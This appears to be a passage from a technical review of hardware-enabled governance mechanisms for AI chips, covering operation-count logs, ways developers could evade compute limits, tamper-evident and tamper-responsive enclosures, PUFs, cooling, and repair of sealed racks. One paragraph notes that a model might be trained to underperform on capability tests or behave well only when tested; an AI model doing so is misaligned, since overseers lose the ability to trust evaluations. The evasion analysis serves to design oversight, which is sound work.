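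The single total is wrong after the last step because chip A adds the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000, which the 3,000 already includes. Keeping only the larger total would not always fix this. If A and B had independently done 2,000 and 1,000 operations and then combined their results, the larger total would be 2,000, but the correct total would be 3,000.

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identity, 12 for the count and one bit to show whether the source is an accelerator or outside data. A log for a million sources would be about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. That is reasonable for large transfers, since 30 megabytes adds 3% to a gigabyte, but the log would double the size of a 30-megabyte message. Intermediate devices could shorten the log by summarising groups of accelerators.

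During a stream of data, the accelerator could keep working after the log has gone out. The interlock would therefore add an allowance for this extra work to the count in advance, and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeded the allowance. The error would not build up from chip to chip, because receivers take the maximum count instead of adding the counts together.

The total can be too high because it includes any earlier work in the session that could have affected the data, whether or not it did. It can also be too low if an accelerator generates many practice answers for another model to learn from and sends only the good ones, because the work on the failed attempts may never enter the recipient's log.

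### The local count

The scheme assumes that each interlock can measure how many operations its own accelerator has done. Power readings could provide this measurement, and Kimpson and colleagues tested how well they work alone. In their setup, an inspector has a perfect meter outside the chip and knows that the declared work ran. The operator controls everything else, including the clock speed and the number format, which change how much energy an operation takes. A cheating operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

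On Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in 8-bit numbers runs twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit numbers. This is a worst-case limit, and no one has shown that a real schedule could reach it, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under added restrictions, which included letting the inspector repeat the declared work at the chip's observed operating point.

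If these percentages held across a group of chips able to do 10²⁷ operations in a year, a 41% gap would leave room for four runs forbidden by the 10²⁶ promise, while a 5.9% gap would not leave room for one. A flexHEG would also have performance counters and kernels to compare with its power readings. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that inspectors could trust such counters only with tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring firmware, which do not yet exist.

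The promise must also specify what counts as an operation. Kimpson and colleagues count the operations the hardware executes, which can differ from the number a model's algorithm requires. An A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so the same limit could allow 32 times as much chip time with 32-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers.

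### Old work disguised as new data

Even a perfect count starts at zero after a restart, so a developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, restart the chips and load the saved model as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences, both of which record the hash and amount of any data that comes from outside.

One defence would require an auditor to inspect the data, perhaps by sampling, and sign a statement that people had produced them. The auditor would also sign a hash of the data, which would have to match the one in the log. Data generated by another model would fail this check unless they came with their own operation log.

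The other option is a delay, under which the device would accept outside data only with proof that the data had existed for a certain time. An auditor could provide this proof, or the developer could publish a hash of the data on a public blockchain, which would show when it appeared. To stop developers from joining runs one after another, the delay might have to last months. Runs carried out in parallel need to exchange data constantly, so a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop developers from joining them, and the interlock could create it by holding the data in a buffer. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, as long as the device kept a running total.

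Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. This is slightly wrong. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays add up to 27 months, and the total would reach 30 only if the runs themselves took at least three. With 16,000 H100s at the peak 8-bit rate, the runs would take about a year, bringing the total to about 39 months. With ten times as many chips, it would be about 28. The delay would be a serious obstacle in a fast-moving field, but a patient developer could still pass the limit.

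### What a chip cannot observe

Developers could also stay under the limit by splitting a system into parts. In a mixture of experts, separate networks handle different kinds of input, and they may exchange so little data that the chips cannot easily detect that they belong to one system. Ten experts trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each would all pass a check at 10²⁶, although the whole system used nine times that. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller experts to perform worse, so they think a limit could still work if it took this trick into account. They also suggest that developers report basic facts about their runs to a regulator, who could look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

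Weights that leave the flexHEG system unencrypted create a similar problem, because someone could train them further or combine them with other models on unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues guess that this would improve a model no more than a tenfold increase in computing power would, and they suggest setting cautious limits for models allowed to leave the system.

More careful counting would not reveal a user's intent. A chip cannot detect whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would have difficulty even detecting that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. A device could still enforce some indirect rules, such as blocking certain kinds of biological data or running only approved models with safeguards.

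"Safe" is also hard to turn into a rule. Governments disagree about whether bias or misinformation makes a model unsafe, so Aarne and Petrie concentrate on the risk that people lose control of a powerful system. Even for that risk, they can offer only partial tests. A rule could require developers to use a certain amount of computing power to supervise each model, but this would not show that the supervision worked. A device could also require a model to pass a test for deception or to score below a limit on dangerous skills. This could be done without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer, and researchers have already built a prototype with existing confidential computing. The harder problem is that a developer may have trained the model to do badly on tests of its abilities, or to behave well only when tested.

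For these reasons, Petrie and colleagues expect people to see some of the information. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules could ban the most clearly dangerous training, while developers would share verified test results for other powerful models. When a claim needs human judgement, the verifier's representative could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they could remember. An AI system might eventually do this instead, making it easier to guarantee that only the conclusion got out. Developers could also keep the logs themselves and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Or they could hand the logs to a regulator after a delay, when the technical secrets in them would be less valuable.

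## The secure enclosure: showing, resisting and reacting to tampering

Receipts, operation counts and rules are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the device. An owner who opened a flexHEG and copied its signing key could forge any receipt, and one who disconnected the guarantee processor could ignore every rule. The secure enclosure has to prevent both, or at least make sure that someone finds out.

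### Three kinds of protection

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps a trace of any intrusion that the intruder cannot remove, for example in a seal or coating that breaks irreversibly. It is useful only if someone examines it afterwards. A tamper-resistant enclosure, such as a bank safe or a layer of epoxy over a circuit board, is difficult to get into, so the attacker needs more time and money, but it doesn't raise an alarm. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an attack in progress and trigger a reaction, usually the erasure of secret keys.

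One device can combine all three, and resistance helps the response by buying time. Let *t*₁ be the time the sensors need to detect an intrusion, *t*₂ the time the response takes, and *T* the time the attacker needs to get from the first detectable disturbance to the protected circuits. The response works only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < *T*.

Faster sensors reduce *t*₁, while a tougher wall increases *T*.

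### Which protection each use needs

| Use of the flexHEG | Likely adversary | Minimum protection |
|---|---|---|
| Proving claims about past work | A company or state that must avoid discovery | Tamper evidence, with inspections |
| Holding an owner to a promise or rule about future work | A state willing to break the rule openly | Detection, then permanent disablement of the accelerator |
| Keeping models and data secret | A thief, possibly an employee | Detection, then erasure of keys and data |

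Tamper evidence is enough when inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. The time between inspections still matters, because a broken enclosure puts in doubt every claim the device has signed since its last clean inspection. A cluster as large as Meta's could pass the 10²⁶ limit in little more than a month, so a yearly inspection could expose a forbidden run but would probably come too late to stop it.

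Even erasing the keys would not be enough against an overt adversary. A government that has abandoned an agreement no longer needs to sign claims and only wants the accelerator to keep working, so Petrie and Aarne want the response to tampering to disable the chip permanently. Evidence of tampering also comes too late to protect secrets, because the thief would already have them when an inspector arrived.

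Petrie and Aarne would start with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years, with usable results in one to three years. They propose a separate project for a tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible.

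### Sensing an intrusion

The most established sensor is a mesh, a fine conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit measures its electrical resistance, which changes if someone cuts or bridges the conductor. Other designs measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store charge, which depends on their shape and spacing.

Manufacturers already combine several sensors in hardware security modules (HSMs), the tamper-protected computers that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys. *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), the abstract of a talk at a camp run by the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), lists carbon meshes, light detectors and temperature sensors among the protections in some HSMs.

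Lid switches, light sensors and meshes suit single chips or modules. For larger structures with complicated shapes, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* describes using radio waves to detect tampering. Antennas send radio waves through the enclosed space, and the signal they receive changes when an object enters or moves, because it depends on everything the waves pass or bounce off. This could suit a whole server better than a mesh. But Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that the prototype they cite had been tested against only one class of probe.

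Some attacks disturb the electronics without breaking the wall. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, temperature and how fast it changes. They also suggest spreading sensors around the device and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that defeating one part would not disable the system.

### Why the sensors need a battery

The tamper sensors need electricity, and the owner can unplug the server, so a battery would keep them running without outside power. In the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues, losing the battery as well triggers the tamper response. Losing outside power alone cannot count as an attack, because owners have ordinary reasons to switch chips off, and Petrie and Aarne's method of counting operations requires a restart before each job.

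Enclosures worked this way for decades. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, reviewed the battery-backed designs and found that their great advantage was immediate detection and response, but that batteries add weight, make the system less robust, complicate shipping and prevent long storage. They also identified a conflict in the design, since a circuit that must run for years on a small battery can draw only a little power, while a sensitive measurement needs more.

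The storage problem could be serious for flexHEGs, which would travel from factory to testing site to customer with their sensors running. If losing battery power destroyed the accelerator, a device left too long in a warehouse would destroy itself. The interim report allows the battery to sit outside the enclosure, where the owner could replace it, but the sensors would need power throughout the replacement.

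### Enclosures that produce their own key

Obermaier and Immler wanted researchers to put more effort into enclosures that need no battery because the wall supplies the secret key. These enclosures use a physically unclonable function (PUF), an object with tiny manufacturing irregularities that a device can measure but nobody can reproduce. The device calculates the key from these measurements each time it is needed, so it doesn't have to store the key.

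Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe an envelope of this type, 18.5 by 9 centimetres and about 0.3 millimetres thick, that wraps around a circuit board. It produces a key in four steps:

1. Two layers of 16 copper electrodes cross each other, which forms 256 small capacitors.
2. A circuit compares the capacitors in pairs and obtains 128 differences, which vary at random from one envelope to the next.
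3. A processor rounds the differences to fixed steps, corrects small errors and calculates a key from the result.
4. The device uses this key to decrypt its other keys.

Drilling through the envelope breaks electrodes and changes the differences, so the processor calculates the wrong key and the other keys stay encrypted without having to be erased. This also protects a device that is switched off, because the key doesn't exist until the device starts up and measures the envelope.

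Temperature changes the measurements too. Garb and colleagues studied 115 flat covers that behave like the envelope. Repeated readings of one cover had a standard deviation of 1.7 femtofarads (a very small unit of capacitance), compared with 30 femtofarads across the differences themselves. At 60°C, some differences had moved by as much as 20 femtofarads from their values at 20°C, although most had moved by less than 10. Error correction strong enough to cancel the effect of heat might also cancel the effect of drilling, and a damaged enclosure would then still produce the right key.

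The proposed solution is a wiretap code, which adds randomness to ordinary error correction so that someone with a slightly distorted copy of a message can recover it, while someone with a more distorted copy cannot. Here, a warm but intact enclosure gives the slightly distorted copy, and a drilled one gives the more distorted copy. In simulations, the method gave 100 bits of security for a 306-bit secret, so an attacker would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ guesses.

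This is good evidence that designers can distinguish heat from damage on a small circuit board, but it doesn't show the same for an AI accelerator. Garb and colleagues took measurements from −20 to 60°C. They mention a commercial HSM that treats only temperatures outside −20 to 100°C as tampering, so a cover for that product would have to work over a wider range than they measured.

Conventional enclosures often need specialised equipment to manufacture. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents a batteryless cover that is easier to make because it uses standard flexible circuit-board technology.

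The remaining weakness is speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that active sensing responds in close to a millisecond, but think that calculating a key from a PUF might take seconds. In tests by Garb and colleagues, measuring one difference took 390 microseconds and measuring all 128 took 50 milliseconds, before any error correction. A smaller measuring chip handles 16 differences at a time, which is faster but less accurate.

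The delay doesn't matter while the device is off. Once the device is running, however, the key is in use inside the processor, and an attacker could act long before the next full measurement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the device could keep probing the enclosure after calculating the key. Using a PUF when the power is off and active sensing when it is on would remove the need for a battery, because a running device has outside power. The device would still need enough stored energy to finish its response if someone cut the power during an attack.

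A PUF enclosure is less suited to enforcing rules. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware or calibration data. Petrie and Aarne point out that a determined state that obtained this material once could use it on all its chips, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They also warn that the key passes through readable circuits whenever the device uses it, so the layout must prevent anyone from reaching those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

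*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) reports that many on-chip physical unclonable functions (PUFs) remain vulnerable to physical cloning and advanced cryptanalysis. The finding doesn't carry over directly to enclosures, which produce their secret in a different way, but it is a reason to test claims that they are unclonable before relying on them.

### What the response does

Neither the 2024 interim report nor the 2025 reports give figures for the losses a false alarm would cause, so the last column of this table is inferred from how each response works.

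| Response | What it stops | Can it be added to existing chips? | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys and data | Theft of secrets and forged claims | Probably, if the keys and sensors are in an added enclosure | Unsaved work, and a device that nobody trusts until it has new keys |
| Wiping boot memory | Starting the device normally | Yes, on systems that allow it | A device out of service until someone restores its firmware |
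| Damage by stored charge | Any further use | Yes | The accelerator |
| Antifuses | Any further use | No | The accelerator |

Erasing the keys is the mildest response, but others need to know when it happens, or the owner could start using a compromised accelerator again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that fails to send one. Unless owners collect the signals themselves and show them to inspectors, this fits poorly with the original flexHEG vision, in which devices never report to an authority.

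Petrie and colleagues propose a stopgap for early systems. Simple sensors would detect unauthorised access, and the system would then erase its working memory and optionally its boot memory, which holds the code that a device needs to start. As with PUF enclosures, an adversary who had obtained a copy of the erased code might be able to restore it on every chip.

The enclosure could use stored electric charge to damage the chip. Capacitors would charge during normal operation and, if the sensors detected tampering, discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy them. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it needs only simple additional circuits and no change to the accelerator die.

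An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that a high voltage permanently closes. Designers could distribute thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator, so that closing them would stop components such as the multiplication circuits from working. Petrie and Aarne call this highly effective, but the antifuses have to be designed into the chip from the start. The interim report leaves open whether an attacker with advanced equipment could repair antifuses quickly enough to restore chips in large numbers.

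Petrie and Aarne also list a more experimental option, a reactive material on the chip that would destroy it with heat. It would not require a new chip design, but according to the interim report, it could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard if designed badly.

### False alarms

Even a low rate of false alarms becomes expensive at the scale of AI training. Suppose that one enclosure in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, and that each alarm permanently disabled the accelerators inside. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators with one enclosure each would lose about 16 accelerators a year. If each enclosure instead held a rack of 72, with the same false alarm rate per enclosure, the average annual loss would still be about 16, but the owner would lose a whole rack about once every four and a half years.

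Adding sensors makes false alarms more likely. If each of *m* sensors has an independent chance *q* of a false alarm in a year, and any one of them can trigger the response, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With 20 sensors and a chance of one in ten thousand each, this is about 0.2%, or 32 of the 16,000 devices. Requiring two sensors to agree would greatly reduce false alarms, but an attacker would have fewer sensors to defeat.

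Sensitivity involves the same tradeoff. The wider the range of temperatures and vibrations an enclosure tolerates, the more room it leaves an attacker. AI accelerators make the choice harder, because they give off far more heat than the processors in an HSM, and the interim report notes that high temperatures may upset the sensors' calibration.

An attacker might also want to set off the tamper response when no tampering has occurred. Rivals who could do this across a country's data centres could destroy the country's computing power without breaking into any buildings. The interim report therefore requires that nobody be able to trigger the response maliciously at scale.

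A sensible way to limit the damage from false alarms is to make the response no harsher than the purpose requires. A flexHEG that only backs up claims can erase its keys and leave the accelerator intact, so the owner loses only time after a false alarm. Destroying the chip is justified only when a promise about the future has to hold against an openly defiant state.

### Keeping the response apart from the guarantee processor

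Petrie and colleagues propose making the tamper detection and response circuits self-contained, so that the guarantee processor cannot trigger the response. The processor communicates with the outside world, and if it could trigger the response, anyone who took control of it or had the power to approve its updates could destroy every device remotely.

Separation also protects the sensors. If a firmware update could change how they worked, a flaw in the update process might let an owner switch them off before opening the enclosure. A fixed circuit with no connection for updates avoids that risk, although nobody could then correct a badly chosen threshold after delivery. The response circuit must still be able to erase the keys in the guarantee processor, so the connection should carry signals only from the response circuit to the processor.

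Petrie and Aarne give two further reasons for keeping the enclosure and the guarantee processor separate. Separation makes both easier to design and deploy, and it lets different parties build them. Rival states might want to divide the work this way because neither would then control both parts.

### How much protection to expect

The August 2024 interim report said it was unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought that such attackers probably could, although the public literature suggested that it was very difficult. Neither report could estimate the cost per device. If developing an attack costs *F* and applying it costs *c* per device, opening *N* devices costs *F* + *cN*. A thief who wants one model pays mainly *F*, while a state that wants to free its whole stock of chips pays mainly *cN*. Even at a hypothetical $10,000 per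 device, opening 16,000 devices would cost $160 million, which a major state could afford. If the enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the chip, the failure rate could matter more than the price, because the state would lose an accelerator with every failed attempt.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing the single enclosure with thousands of independent security blocks built into each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a large number of them. Each block would check a licence before allowing the logic it guards to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this leaves every block physically exposed on the chip's surface. The blocks could be combined with an enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne favour a similar layering, in which a larger enclosure keeps attackers' tools away from protections on the chip itself.

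Makers of the best enclosures publish little about how they work. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to attackers having the advantage in this field and obscurity being a common defence. Such secrecy is hard to reconcile with flexHEG, because rival states would want to examine an enclosure before relying on it. A physical unclonable function (PUF) may suit an open design better than a conventional mesh, because its key comes from irregularities that differ between devices. Publishing the design would help an attacker plan but would not reveal any device's key.

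An enclosure cannot protect a chip from a backdoor planted before the factory sealed the enclosure, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for chip providers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacturing and integration.

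## Cooling, cabling and repair at the scale of AI hardware

The enclosures described so far mostly protect one small circuit board that gives off little heat and needs only a few wires to the outside, so their walls can be almost unbroken. An AI server has to move far more heat and data through the wall, and its parts fail often enough that technicians need to reach them. A larger enclosure makes cooling and cabling easier but repair harder.

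### How much heat has to get out

Petrie and Aarne take Nvidia's B200 as their example, a Blackwell accelerator that gives off up to 1,200 watts. A rack of 72 would give off about 86 kilowatts from the accelerators alone. The flow of water needed to carry away heat *P* is

flow = *P* ÷ (*c* × Δ*T*),

where *c* is the heat capacity of water, about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree, and Δ*T* is how much the water warms up. With a rise of 10°C, 86 kilowatts takes about 2 kilograms of water a second.

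The racks of 2026 need more cooling. *Vera Rubin*, a hardware analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), reports that Nvidia's Rubin accelerator draws 1,800 watts in its efficient setting and up to 2,300 in its fastest. Nvidia's planning figure for a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which also contains CPUs, switches and network cards, is 227 kilowatts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*, the next generation, Rubin Ultra, may reach 3,600 watts per accelerator and could require new cold plates or even immersion in liquid.

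| Heat source | Heat | Water needed at a 10°C rise |
|---|---|---|
| 72 B200s at 1,200 W | 86 kW | 2.1 kg/s |
| 72 Rubins at 1,800 W | 130 kW | 3.1 kg/s |
| 72 Rubins at 2,300 W | 166 kW | 4.0 kg/s |
| Whole Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | 5.4 kg/s |

Carrying 5.4 kilograms of water a second at two metres a second takes a pipe about 6 centimetres wide. The rack needs one pipe in and one out, and either would be wide enough for an attacker's tools.

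Blackwell racks need air cooling as well as liquid. According to Chu and colleagues, liquid provides 85% of the cooling in the racks' server trays and air provides 15%. If that split held for a 100-kilowatt rack, about 1.2 cubic metres of air would have to pass through the enclosure every second. Rubin trays have no fans and use only liquid, so a sealed version could do without the largest openings, which are for air.

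### Getting the heat through the wall

One option is to put the barrier between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which the coolant flows. No coolant would then cross the boundary, but the barrier has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* ÷ (*k* × *A*),

where *d* is the thickness, *k* the material's heat conductivity and *A* the area. A tamper-detecting mesh needs electrical insulation around its conductors, and ordinary plastics conduct heat poorly, at roughly 0.2 watts per metre per degree. Suppose the heat leaves through 50 square centimetres. A plastic layer only a hundredth of a millimetre thick would then make a B200 12°C hotter, and a Rubin at full power 23°C hotter. Some ceramics insulate electrically but conduct heat hundreds of times better, so the idea depends heavily on the material.

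Small temperature changes already matter to operators. Warmer midday air made the training speed of Meta's Llama 3 vary by 1–2% over the day, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Rubin has a layer of liquid metal between the chip's lid and the cold plate, and Nvidia plates both surfaces with gold to stop corrosion. A barrier would have to fit into that joint without impairing it.

The second option keeps both the cold plate and its coolant inside the enclosure, in a closed loop. A heat exchanger at the enclosure wall passes the heat to water outside, so no pipe runs from the outside to the chips. In data centres, a coolant distribution unit already transfers heat this way from the racks' loop to the building's loop. If the enclosure surrounded both the racks and this unit, the unit's existing heat exchanger could separate the coolant inside from the water outside.

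A smaller enclosure would need an additional heat exchanger and its own pump. Heat flows through an exchanger only if the water outside is cooler than the water inside. Nvidia designed Rubin for coolant that arrives at 45°C, partly so that many sites can use outdoor air instead of chillers. If the extra exchanger needed a difference of 5°C, the building would have to supply water at 40°C, or the chips would run 5°C hotter.

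Petrie and Aarne's third suggestion is to pass air or liquid through a metal-coated foam. The foam would leave no straight path into the enclosure, and radio sensors would detect changes to its shape. This suits air-cooled servers, which cannot easily use a closed loop. However, foam resists the flow and can trap dirt. Nvidia says Rubin's cooling system moves nearly twice as much liquid as Blackwell's at the same pump pressure. A foam filter in the line would cancel some of that gain.

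### Getting the data through the wall

Each Rubin accelerator can send 1.8 terabytes a second to the others in its rack over NVLink, but only about 0.2 terabytes a second to the rest of the cluster. An enclosure around a single accelerator has to let both kinds of traffic through, while one around the whole rack has to pass only the traffic to the rest of the cluster, which is about a ninth as much per accelerator.

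Encryption reduces the need to enclose the whole rack. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin rack encrypts traffic between its accelerators and between accelerators and CPUs with almost no loss of speed, so someone who tapped the NVLink connections between two sealed trays would learn little. But Nvidia's hardware and firmware control this encryption, so a rival state would have to trust Nvidia. An open guarantee processor is meant to make that trust unnecessary.

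Chu and colleagues identify cables as the main point of failure when workers assemble Blackwell trays. The Rubin tray uses connectors between circuit boards instead of internal cables. Nvidia's chief executive said this cut assembly time from two hours to five minutes. Technicians should have fewer reasons to open a sealed tray that has no loose cables.

The parts that link a tray to the outside network are harder to deal with. Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light, fail regularly in large clusters. If the network card encrypted the data before it reached the transceivers, they could stay outside the enclosure, where anyone could replace them. In the Rubin tray, however, each front module holds two network cards, two transceiver sockets and a slot for a storage drive. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, so protecting it would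 mean either sealing in the other parts or redesigning the module.

Rubin also makes that plan harder for outsiders. Chu and colleagues list only three parts of the tray that Nvidia lets customers replace: the data processor for the external network, the power module and the management modules. The cards that connect accelerators across racks are not on the list.

### Where to draw the boundary

Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an enclosure should hold one chip or several under a single guarantee processor. The table compares the options for the Rubin rack.

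| Boundary | Heat path | What crosses the wall | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Ease of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Through a thin barrier under the cold plate | Power and every data link | 1 | Needs the chip's maker |
| Board | Cold plate inside, coolant pipes through the wall | Power, coolant, NVLink, links to the network cards | 2 | Needs the board's maker |
| Tray | The same | Power, coolant, NVLink, network | 4 | Moderate, since trays have standard sizes |
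| Rack | Coolant pipes or an exchanger at the wall | Power, coolant, network | 72 | Easier, since the chips can stay as they are |
| Building | The building's cooling plant | Power, water, outside network | Thousands | Easiest |

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator closely. But a larger wall has more room for flaws, and one successful attack exposes more chips. The manufacturer could add a chip-level enclosure early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need specialised equipment to open it, such as a machine that cuts circuits with a focused beam of ions.

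At the largest scale, the enclosure is a guarded building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes related proposals that monitor the edge of a cluster instead of sealing its chips, including network taps and "digital perimeters" that commit to a record of the cluster's traffic. Technicians work inside the boundary, which makes repairs simple but gives weak protection against an owner whose staff want to tamper with the hardware. The largest clusters also don't fit in one building, so some of their traffic would have to cross open ground.

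### How often a sealed rack would need attention

The Llama 3 run gives a first estimate. On 16,000 accelerators, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That is about 327 hardware interruptions. Scaled to 72 accelerators and a full year, it comes to

327 × (72 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 10.

Most of the planned interruptions didn't require anyone to open a server. Meta stopped the job at least once a day for maintenance such as firmware and operating-system upgrades.

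Newer figures vary widely. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a later Meta job with about 32,000 accelerators, and again attributes 78% to hardware. It estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes at that size. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where the vendor had to repair many of the failures.

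| Evidence | Events per 72 accelerators per year |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 13, of which 10 from hardware |
| Meta, 32,000 accelerators | 8, of which 6 from hardware |
| Meta, 100,000 accelerators | 21 |
| Estimate in *From Detection to Recovery* | 13 |
| IBM | 2 to 5 |

The second and last rows assume eight accelerators per server, and the last also assumes that IBM's rate is per server. The two Meta figures from 2026 are inconsistent, since the rate on 32,000 accelerators, scaled to 100,000, would give one failure every 50 minutes. Six to ten hardware interruptions a year is a reasonable working range for a 72-chip rack, but most of this evidence comes from servers older than the racks a flexHEG would have to enclose.

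Interruptions also don't always require repairs. Salpekar and colleagues found that rebooting the server usually cleared faults in the operating system's core, and that seven faulty machines caused all 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations. Faults in the accelerators, mostly in their high-bandwidth memory, caused about 32% of the 678 interruptions, or 2.4 a year per 72 chips. Cooling caused only two, which is encouraging for a sealed coolant loop, although the loop would add parts that can fail.

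It is also unclear how often the links between servers and switches fail. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that, even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links would have its first failure within half an hour. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators with one link each would lose about 14 links a year. In Meta's data, switches and cables caused only about 0.4 interruptions a year per 72 accelerators. Meta counted only failures that stopped a job, but the gap is large enough to suggest that links last longer than five years on average.

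### Spare chips

A rack that nobody may open could carry spare accelerators. If all 2.4 accelerator faults a year were permanent, the rack would lose about 10 accelerators on average over four years. It would need 15 spares, or 21% more chips, to have a 95% chance of not running short in that time. If only one fault in four were permanent, five spares, or 7% more chips, would be enough. By Petrie and Aarne's rough scale of what owners would accept, the first case would need strong political support, and even the second is more than regulation alone would justify.

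Spare chips work better in some networks than in others. Any accelerator in an NVL72 rack can reach any other through the switches, so a spare can take over from a failed one. Google's TPUs connect in a grid, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Nvidia says its Rubin rack can run with some trays missing and can redirect traffic around an offline switch, which would help a sealed rack keep working after failures.

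Software can also make repairs less urgent. Meta already keeps standby accelerators to replace failed ones. Salpekar and colleagues add a method that splits a training job into groups, so that a failure restarts only one group while the others continue. They calculate that with about 100,000 accelerators, this would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. A broken unit could then wait for an inspector without stopping the whole job.

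### Supervised opening

An alternative is to allow repairs but supervise them. Petrie and Aarne suggest controlled-access protocols so that a technician could not use a repair to hide tampering. The main difficulty is the number of repairs. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,390 racks. If each rack needed ten repairs a year, inspectors would have to supervise about 38 a day, and at six a year they would still have about 23.

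Waiting for an inspector also reduces computing time. If each of ten repairs a year took a rack out of service for a week, the rack would be idle 19% of the time. If each tray were sealed separately, a repair would idle only four accelerators, and the rack would lose about 1% of its computing time. Owners of sealed racks could instead let faults build up and repair several in one visit.

Supervised repair is hard to combine with an enclosure that destroys the accelerator when opened. The sensors cannot distinguish a technician from a thief, so the device would need a maintenance mode that switches them off. Anyone who obtained the code for that mode could open every device undetected. Petrie and colleagues also want the tamper response to be separate from the guarantee processor, which leaves no obvious way to send the command for maintenance mode securely.

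### Sealed replacement units

Technicians could replace a whole sealed unit instead of opening anything on site. The Rubin tray already comes close to allowing this. Coolant enters and leaves through quick-release connectors, power and NVLink connect at the back, and the rest of the rack can keep running while a tray is out. The failed tray would go to a trusted facility, which would open, repair and reseal it and give it new keys.

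The number of spare trays needed depends on how long each repair takes. If a rack has ten failures a year and each repair takes a month, an average of 10 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 0.8, of its 18 trays would be away at any time, which is less than 5%. The facility would still have to open as many trays as before, but inspectors could supervise all the work in one place instead of travelling to every data centre.

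This calculation holds only if opening a tray does no lasting damage, as with a tamper-evident seal or a response that just erases keys. If the response destroyed the accelerators, replacing a failed drive or network card inside the tray could destroy four working chips. At six failures a year, a rack would lose up to 24 accelerators, a third of its total. A device meant to withstand an openly hostile state would therefore need an enclosure that leaves the less reliable parts outside. A chip-sized enclosure would do this, and opening it would destroy only the accelerator that had already failed, but it would require the thin barrier under the cold plate and the manufacturer's cooperation.

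## Hardware security modules and the FIPS 140 standard

The commercial product closest to a flexHEG enclosure is the hardware security module (HSM), which does calculations with secret keys inside a tamper-protected casing. A server sends the HSM a request, such as a message to sign, and gets back the result. The key never leaves the casing in readable form, so someone who breaks into the server cannot copy it.

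Banks use HSMs because a few keys protect a very large number of customers. Most banks used to calculate each customer's original PIN from the account number and a secret key. One key could cover tens of thousands of accounts, and a thief who copied it could work out all their PINs. Certificate authorities, which sign the digital certificates that let a web browser confirm it has reached the right site, also need to protect their keys. Anyone who copied an authority's signing key could issue convincing certificates for other people's sites. A guarantee processor's signing key would need the same protection.

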